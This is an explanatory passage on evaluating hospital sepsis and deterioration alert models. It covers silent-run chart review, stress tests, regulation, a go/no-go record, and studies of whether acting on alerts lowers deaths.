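During a silent run, reviewers can use patient charts to examine the model's actual alerts, which they cannot do in an audit of the label. They should read the charts of all patients with an alert, all patients with the label but no alert, and a random sample of patients with neither.

Hospitals may want to skip the last set, because nearly all of those charts will be uneventful. Suppose a silent run covers 10,000 stays on wards like the invented one. The label identifies 300 patients with sepsis, and the model flags 180 of them. The model also flags 970 patients without the label, who are counted as false alarms. The remaining 8,730 have neither an alert nor the label. Now suppose the label missed sepsis in 30 of the 970 and 90 of the 8,730.

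| Charts reviewed | Known sepsis cases | Flagged | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (label only) | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Alerts and labelled misses | 330 | 210 | 64% |
| Those, plus patients with neither | 420 | 210 | 50% |

Reviewing only the alerts and known misses makes the model look better than scoring it against the label alone, because reviewers find deteriorating patients the label missed only if the model flagged them.

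The random sample has to be large. In 300 of the 8,730 charts, reviewers would expect to find about three cases of sepsis, each representing 29 patients. Finding three cases would be compatible with a total of about 20 to 250 hidden cases, and so with a sensitivity from roughly 60% down to 36%. Oversampling patients who died or went to intensive care makes the search more efficient, as in the label audit. But some charts should still be drawn at random, because a search based on recorded warning signs can miss patients whose signs nobody recorded.

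Two clinicians should again review each chart without knowing the score or the label. To hide which set a chart came from, the hospital can mix the charts and show each one in two stages. First the reviewer sees the record up to the time of the alert and judges whether staff had already recognised the problem. Then the reviewer sees the rest and decides whether the patient had sepsis. Patients without an alert need a cut-off at a comparable time, or reviewers will be able to tell which they are. A third clinician can settle disagreements. Reviewing 200 alerts, 120 missed cases and 300 unflagged patients at 15 minutes a chart would take the first two reviewers a combined 310 hours.

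The team should record why the model missed each case. Some patients may have scored just below the threshold, and others may have had late inputs. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* describes a patient whom none of its models identified as high-risk. The patient's highest predicted risk of death was 18%, and experts who reviewed the case found that the laboratory values did not clearly show the deterioration. Lowering the threshold slightly would not prevent that kind of miss, but adding vital signs or nurses' observations might.

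### Testing with constructed patients

Even a long silent run may include few patients with some rare, dangerous conditions. A *stress test* adds constructed patients with these conditions. The tester takes a real record, edits it to show a dangerous condition, and checks whether the score changes.

Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. They started with records of patients who had survived with healthy vital signs, then replaced one or more signs with dangerous values. One constructed patient might breathe far too slowly for all 48 hours while everything else stayed normal. The researchers labelled such patients as likely to die, so a good model should have predicted a high risk of death for them.

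The models failed to recognise 66% of the constructed conditions overall, according to the paper. The table shows the average share that three of the models recognised.

| Model | One abnormal vital sign | Several abnormal vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 38% | 6% |
| LSTM, a neural network for data that change over time | 38% | 46% |
| Channel-wise LSTM, which first processes each sign separately | 22% | 69% |

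None of the three raised an alert for very slow breathing or low blood sugar. When six vital signs were all dangerously high, logistic regression gave every patient a lower risk than the healthy original. The channel-wise network gave a risk near zero to 15 patients with severe loss of consciousness.

The researchers also created 12 artificial records of patients who got steadily worse, using an algorithm that repeatedly changed a healthy record in the direction that most increased the LSTM's error. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 should be rated high risk. On average, the models detected 44% of them. Training with extra artificial examples of patients who died helped little. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, responded better overall but still missed very slow breathing.

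Pias and colleagues conclude that models trained only on patient data have dangerous blind spots. The results support that conclusion for these research models, but the 66% does not estimate how many real patients a hospital's model would miss. Nearly all of the 177,507 constructed patients came from five real records. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the constructed patients, and the researchers inferred the other labels from published normal ranges. A real patient who breathes very slowly for two days would also usually have other abnormal signs, which might raise the score.

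The label is also questionable. Prompt treatment may keep deaths rare among patients with low blood sugar, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. A low predicted risk of death could then be accurate under usual care but still be the wrong output for an alert meant to bring a nurse.

A hospital can avoid much of the argument about labels by testing which way a score moves when the inputs change. For example, the score should rise when the tester lowers a test patient's blood pressure from 120 to 70, and it should not fall when a lactate result is removed. Adding an antibiotic order while leaving every vital sign unchanged shows how strongly the model depends on doctors' suspicions, and delaying all vital signs by two hours shows how much it depends on prompt charting. The hospital should run these tests in a copy of the record system so that no test patient appears on a real ward list.

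Pias and colleagues suggest putting simple rules in front of a model that fails. For instance, a breathing rate below eight breaths a minute could trigger a call to the nurse whatever the model's score.

### What the rules require

No US or EU rule makes a hospital do all of this. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four conditions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about patients, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. A complex score used to call a nurse to an emergency may not meet the last condition. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a regulated device. The agency revised that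 guidance in January 2026, so hospitals should ask vendors in writing whether the FDA has authorised a product and, if not, which exemption they rely on.

When the FDA reviews software, it examines evidence for the use the manufacturer claims. This may involve testing a sepsis model against a reference standard for sepsis, but the standard need not match a particular hospital's goal. Authorisation also does not usually mean that researchers have shown a benefit to patients. A study of 1,357 authorised AI devices found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness and that 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials (HealthDay, *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices*, 2026). The study was based on trial registries and publications, so it would have missed unpublished evidence.

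US transparency rules for health record software require developers to disclose a model's output and intended use, which helps a hospital compare the model's target with the hospital's goal. The rules don't require developers to prove that the two match. The government has proposed removing these rules.

EU law comes closer to requiring that evidence. Under the Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from an independent assessor. Under official EU guidance from 2020, the manufacturer should show a "valid clinical association", meaning that the software's output is linked to the condition it is supposed to concern. The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need an independent assessment. Developers must state their assumptions about what their data are meant to measure, and the data must suit the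 system's purpose. A developer who used cost as a proxy for medical need would have to state that assumption. But under the 2024 text, these duties apply to medical devices only from August 2027, and the European Commission has proposed a later date.

Models that hospitals build themselves are the most likely to go without outside review. The EU device regulation lets hospitals make and use their own software without an independent assessor if they meet certain conditions, such as documenting why no equivalent product on the market would meet their needs. The US transparency rules cover tools supplied by the electronic record vendor, but not those a hospital builds or buys elsewhere. US device law also excludes software for administrative support. A care-management score might count as administrative support, in which case the FDA would never review a model like the one that scored Black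 patients too low.

### The go or no-go record

A hospital should put its decision on one page that the people responsible can sign. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS evaluation of lung cancer software, used the results of a silent run to choose settings and prepare a formal safety case.

The record should name the uses that the hospital has not approved. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* describes a model for predicting death in hospital, which its developers meant to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. During planning, somebody asked whether it could also triage patients. The record should also include a rule for switching the model off. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required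 inputs are unavailable or its performance falls outside preset limits.

Here is a completed record for the silent run of 10,000 stays. The results and pass marks are invented, and a real hospital would set its own pass marks.

| Item | Requirement set before the run | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Bedside check for possible sepsis on adult wards | No change | Yes |
| Uses not approved | Discharge decisions, reduced monitoring, automatic treatment | Listed in staff training | Yes |
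| Model | Same version, threshold and muting rule throughout | No changes | Yes |
| Size of run | At least 93 labelled sepsis cases | 300 | Yes |
| Label | Misses no more than 20% of cases found by reviewers | Misses about 29% | **No** |
| Sensitivity after chart review | At least 40% at the low end of the range | 50% (36–60%) | **No** |
| Useful warnings | At least 15% of cases flagged before staff acted | About 19% | Yes |
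| Correct alerts | At least 10% after muting | 11% | Yes |
| Workload | No more than 6 alerts on 95% of shifts | More than 6 on 2% of shifts | Yes |
| Late inputs | 90% of vital signs reach the model within 30 minutes | 93% | Yes |
| Missing scores | No usable score for at most 5% of septic patients | 4% | Yes |
| Patient groups | No group's sensitivity more than 10 points below average | Largest gap 7 points | Yes |
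| Stress tests | Score moves the right way in all 20 tests, or a separate rule covers the failure | 19 passed; a rule covers slow breathing | Yes |
| Legal status | Written statement from the vendor | On file | Yes |
| Switching off | A named doctor can suspend the model at any hour | Named and tested | Yes |
| **Decision** | Every requirement met | **No-go.** Review more unflagged charts, improve the label, retrain, and repeat the run on new patients | |

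## Testing whether acting on the alerts helps patients

Even an excellent silent run can't show whether patients do better when staff act on the alerts. To find out, researchers have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the alerts. Singla and colleagues concluded in 2026 that developers of real-time sepsis models still need to demonstrate a consistent benefit. More studies have measured outcomes for deterioration alerts, but the quality of their designs varies a lot.

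### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

One of the largest studies, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020), tested the hourly Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California. Alerts go to a specially trained nurse working remotely, never straight to the ward. This nurse reads the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can start treatment, arrange intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. Rapid response nurses are on duty day and night and have no regular patients.

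Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues studied hospital stays in which a patient crossed the alert threshold. They compared 15,487 stays in which this happened after the hospital had started the programme with 28,462 in which it happened while no alerts were going out. Within 30 days of crossing the threshold, 15.8% of patients died in the group with the programme and 20.4% in the group without alerts. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.90).

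This design is called a *staggered rollout*. Unlike a simple before-and-after study, it includes hospitals still waiting to start, which show what would have happened without the alerts. Suppose deaths among flagged patients fall from 20% to 16% at a hospital that has started, and from 20% to 18% over the same months at one that hasn't. Half of the first hospital's improvement probably reflects a general trend.

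The comparison can be misleading if the early hospitals differ from the late ones in ways that change over time, or if something else changes when the alerts start. At Kaiser, only the order of the first three hospitals was random, and the rest were ordered for practical and geographic reasons. The first four hospitals accounted for 60% of the stays after launch, so the result depends heavily on them.

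A bigger puzzle is why fewer patients died, since Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant change in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave, or what patients decided about resuscitation. Staff may have changed care in ways the records missed, such as giving the same treatments sooner. Escobar and colleagues also could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture. A general improvement should have helped patients who never crossed the threshold too, but their relative risk of death was 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02), which leaves room for only a small benefit. Still, a new culture might mostly help the sickest patients, who are also the ones who trigger alerts.

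### A widely used score with middling accuracy

Many more hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which Epic released in 2017 (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023, *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*). The index is a logistic regression that combines 31 measurements into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared it with five other scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. A patient counted as deteriorating if, within 24 hours of a score, they died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The table shows three of the six scores, with high-risk thresholds set so that all three had about the same specificity.

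| | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, a machine-learning model | 0.895 | 42.5% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS, a score that staff can work out by hand | 0.829 | 31.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 24.2% | 14.5% | 1 hour |

The paper lists AgileMD, which makes eCART, among its authors' affiliations, so the first row should be read with some caution. That affiliation doesn't explain why a free score that needs no computer did better than Epic's.

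### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

Stanford Hospital used the index on general medical wards, with an alert at a score of 65. The alert called for the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist of possible reasons for deterioration, but didn't require any particular treatment.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of alerts using a *regression discontinuity*. A patient whose score peaks at 64.8 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 65.2, but only the second crosses the alert threshold of 65. The researchers plotted the rate of bad outcomes against patients' highest scores and fitted separate lines below and above 65. If nothing else changes at 65, a gap between the lines at that point is the effect of the alert.

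Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold. The outcome was an escalation of care, meaning a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Alerts lowered the rate by an estimated 10.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The death rate fell by an estimated 0.4 points, but the interval ran from a 6.4-point fall to a 5.6-point rise, so the study doesn't show whether the alerts saved lives.

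This design fails if staff can change scores to move patients across the threshold, or if patients just above it differ from those just below. Gallo and colleagues found no bunching of scores at 65 and no jump there in age or other illnesses. Among patients whose scores nobody could see, they found no clear difference in outcomes between the two sides of the threshold. The result depends on the range of scores included, because the interval includes zero when that range extends more than nine points on either side. It also applies only to patients near the threshold. In Edelson and colleagues' data, an alert at 65 would have caught just 30% of deteriorations.

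I find the outcome harder to accept than the method.

Two of its three parts, team calls and transfers, are decisions by staff. A nurse and doctor who have just discussed a patient may handle the problem themselves instead of calling the team. The absence of a call could therefore mean that the patient recovered sooner, or only that the nurse and doctor did the team's work.

### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

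RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, counts an increase in rapid response team calls as part of the success of its alerts. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a score of 60 or more triggers a text message to the team, bypassing the bedside nurse. RWJBarnabas piloted this at its main hospital in May 2023, tried it at three more hospitals later that year and then extended it to the rest.

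The results, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, cover 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the launch. Team activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The odds of death fell by 24% according to the raw percentages, but by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients in the before and after periods. The adjusted fall is roughly three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk stays, while 12 more stays per 100 had a team call. If the extra calls explained the whole fall, about one in four would have saved a life, which seems too high for a bedside visit. Some of the fall could have come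 from earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway.

Other changes could account for more. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a news item from an association of nursing leaders, reports that the health system also introduced a sepsis alert and began reviewing patients' deaths in the same period. The hospitals were also still moving to Epic's record software, which can change what staff record and therefore which patients reach a score of 60. If more mild cases reached that score, the death rate would fall without any lives being saved, as with changes in sepsis coding. The rate counted only deaths in hospital, so discharging more dying patients to hospice care would also lower it.

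The researchers credited staff training, greater awareness and the alerts together, and one of them, Stephen O'Mahony, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". HIT Consultant (2026) was less careful, writing that the team had "proved" that early bedside care can reverse deterioration.

### Two sepsis systems

TREWS, a sepsis alert system from Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Adams, Henry and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis who had received no antibiotics before the alert. Patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest.

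However, all of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick confirmation with slow or no confirmation. Clinicians may respond fastest when the infection is obvious and easy to treat, or when the ward is quiet, and patients would do better either way even if the alert were useless. Adjusting for severity removes only the recorded differences.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024) compared outcomes before and after two San Diego emergency departments began using COMPOSER, the model that can abstain. Deaths among septic patients fell by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), and staff completed the recommended early treatment more often. The rise in treatment makes it more believable that the alert reduced deaths. But the period after launch lasted only about five months, and the study had no hospital without the alert for comparison, so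 the general trend is unknown.

### Randomised trials

Random assignment deals with most of these problems, because chance decides who gets the alerts. A 2014 trial by Kollef and colleagues randomised individual patients on general wards, with alerts going straight to a rapid response team. According to a summary by Escobar and colleagues, hospital stays were shorter, but intensive care admissions and deaths did not change. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest effect on deaths. A commentary, *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts*, points out that many alerts may have come when patients were not deteriorating, and that they took up staff time at a hospital that already had a response team.

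When the same nurses care for patients with and without alerts, what they learn from the alerts can improve care for both groups. A *cluster-randomised* trial avoids much of this overlap by assigning whole units instead of individual patients. NEJM Journal Watch describes one with 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the warning system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This 42% relative reduction is far larger than those in the other studies, so a second trial is worth running before other hospitals rely on the result.

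This system uses nurses' documentation, so it depends on staff already being worried. That dependence was a weakness in the sepsis models, but it may be why this system helps, since a nurse can be worried about a patient for hours before the doctor hears of it.

### Why the better model can save fewer people

An alert prevents a death only if the model flags the patient in time, somebody acts, and the action works. Suppose 100 patients will die of a deterioration that staff could treat:

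| | Flagged in time | Share of alerts acted on | Share saved by treatment | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling model, dedicated team | 49 | 90% | 20% | 9 |
| Better model, overloaded ward nurses | 80 | 30% | 20% | 5 |
| Better model, dedicated team, ineffective treatment | 80 | 90% | 0% | 0 |

The figures are invented, except for 49%, which is the sensitivity of Kaiser's model at its alert threshold. Real programmes show similar contrasts. NEWS ranked patients better than Epic's index at Yale, but an automated version of it changed neither deaths nor intensive care admissions in a study by Bedoya and colleagues. Escobar and colleagues note that nurses in that study largely ignored it. Kaiser's remote nurses solve that problem, but 21 hospitals share their cost, and a single hospital may not be able to afford them.

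Calling a rapid response team sooner helps patients only if the team itself does, and this last step between alert and outcome is the least certain. AONL's *Study: Rapid response teams not associated with mortality reduction* summarises research on 56 American hospitals that introduced such teams. Deaths were then lower than expected at only four of the hospitals and higher than expected at two.

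It therefore helps to know what staff did after an alert. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a British hospital where monitors sent abnormal vital signs to the response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs that open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. The study is weaker than Kaiser's because it is a simple before-and-after comparison, but it shows a change in treatment that could explain the change in deaths.

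### An alert that creates its own label

Recalculating the Epic index's accuracy after launch can be a badly misleading check of whether it still works, because an alert can cause one of the events that the index is supposed to predict. According to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021), the index's label is any one of four events: transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest, death or a rapid response call. An alert that summons the rapid response team produces the last of these.

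(Epic has not published the details, and *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* describes a label without team calls. The problem arises in any case if a hospital counts those calls when it evaluates or retrains the model.)

Rapid response calls can make up most of the events in a composite label. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* (Steitz, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) recorded deterioration in 6,214 hospital stays, and 66% of the events were rapid response calls.

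In an invented example, the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. "Serious events" are deaths, arrests and transfers to intensive care. After launch, alerts bring the team to 40 flagged patients who would otherwise have had no serious event.

| | Silent run | Live, alerts help nobody | Live, alerts halve serious events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with any event | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Unflagged patients with any event | 30 | 30 | 30 |
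| PPV, any event | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, any event | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| Flagged patients with a serious event | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Unflagged patients with a serious event | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Sensitivity, serious events | 40% | 40% | 25% |

The PPV triples although the model hasn't changed, and it rises by the same amount whether the alerts help nobody or prevent four serious events. Patients who avoid a serious event have a team call on record, so they still count as correct predictions. Removing team calls from the label reveals the benefit, but as a fall in sensitivity, which a hospital could mistake for a sign that the model is failing.

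Retraining the model on these records reinforces its errors. Suppose the old model scores elderly patients with a harmless fast pulse too highly. The team visits them, the visits are recorded as deteriorations, and the new model scores such patients even higher. Patients whom the old model missed don't get these labels. The model's predictions thus help create the evidence for them, as with self-fulfilling predictions about comatose patients. Leaving team calls out of the label stops this loop but brings back decision dependency, because patients whom the team rescued will look safe in the data.

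The safest training data come from before the launch or from a silent run. Stanford validated the index that way on 6,232 stays before using it and found an AUROC of 0.70 for events 6 to 18 hours ahead. Such data go out of date, so a hospital will eventually need new ones. It could withhold a small random share of alerts for patients near the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful, and use those patients' outcomes for both evaluation and training. An ethics committee would have to approve this, and staff would have to remain free to call the team for any patient.

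### What to track after launch

An outcome is safer to track if the alert can change it only by changing the patient's health. None is perfect.

| Outcome | How it can change without any change in health | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response calls | The alert itself brings the team | Measuring workload |
| Transfers to intensive care | The team moves patients sooner, or feels able to keep them on the ward | Together with how ill patients are on arrival |
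| Cardiac arrests on wards | More patients decide against resuscitation | Together with deaths |
| Deaths in hospital | More patients leave for hospice care | Together with deaths after discharge |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Different kinds of patient arrive | Main outcome, adjusted for illness on admission |

Hospitals disagree about whether rapid response calls and intensive care transfers should rise or fall. Duke's programme aims to reduce both, according to DIHI, while calls rose by half in New Jersey. Edelson and colleagues cite a study of an earlier version of eCART in which transfers happened earlier and more often while deaths fell. A hospital aiming for fewer transfers would have judged that programme a failure.

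The hospital should count deaths among all ward patients, including those who never trigger an alert, because nurses may give them less attention while caring for those who do. If the hospital also tracks flagged patients separately, it should apply one fixed version of the score to records from before and after the launch, as Kaiser did, so that the group is defined the same way in both periods.

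Few hospitals can detect an effect on deaths by themselves. Kaiser's estimate amounts to three fewer deaths per 1,000 ward patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 30-day deaths from 5.4% to 5.1%, a hospital would need about 87,000 stays before the launch and as many after it. At 1,000 stays a month, that would take about seven years before and seven years after. Hospitals can pool their data, and preferably launch the alerts in a randomised order. Meanwhile, each hospital can track a measure that responds sooner, such as the time from a patient's first dangerous vital sign to treatment, provided that staff measure vital signs as often as before.
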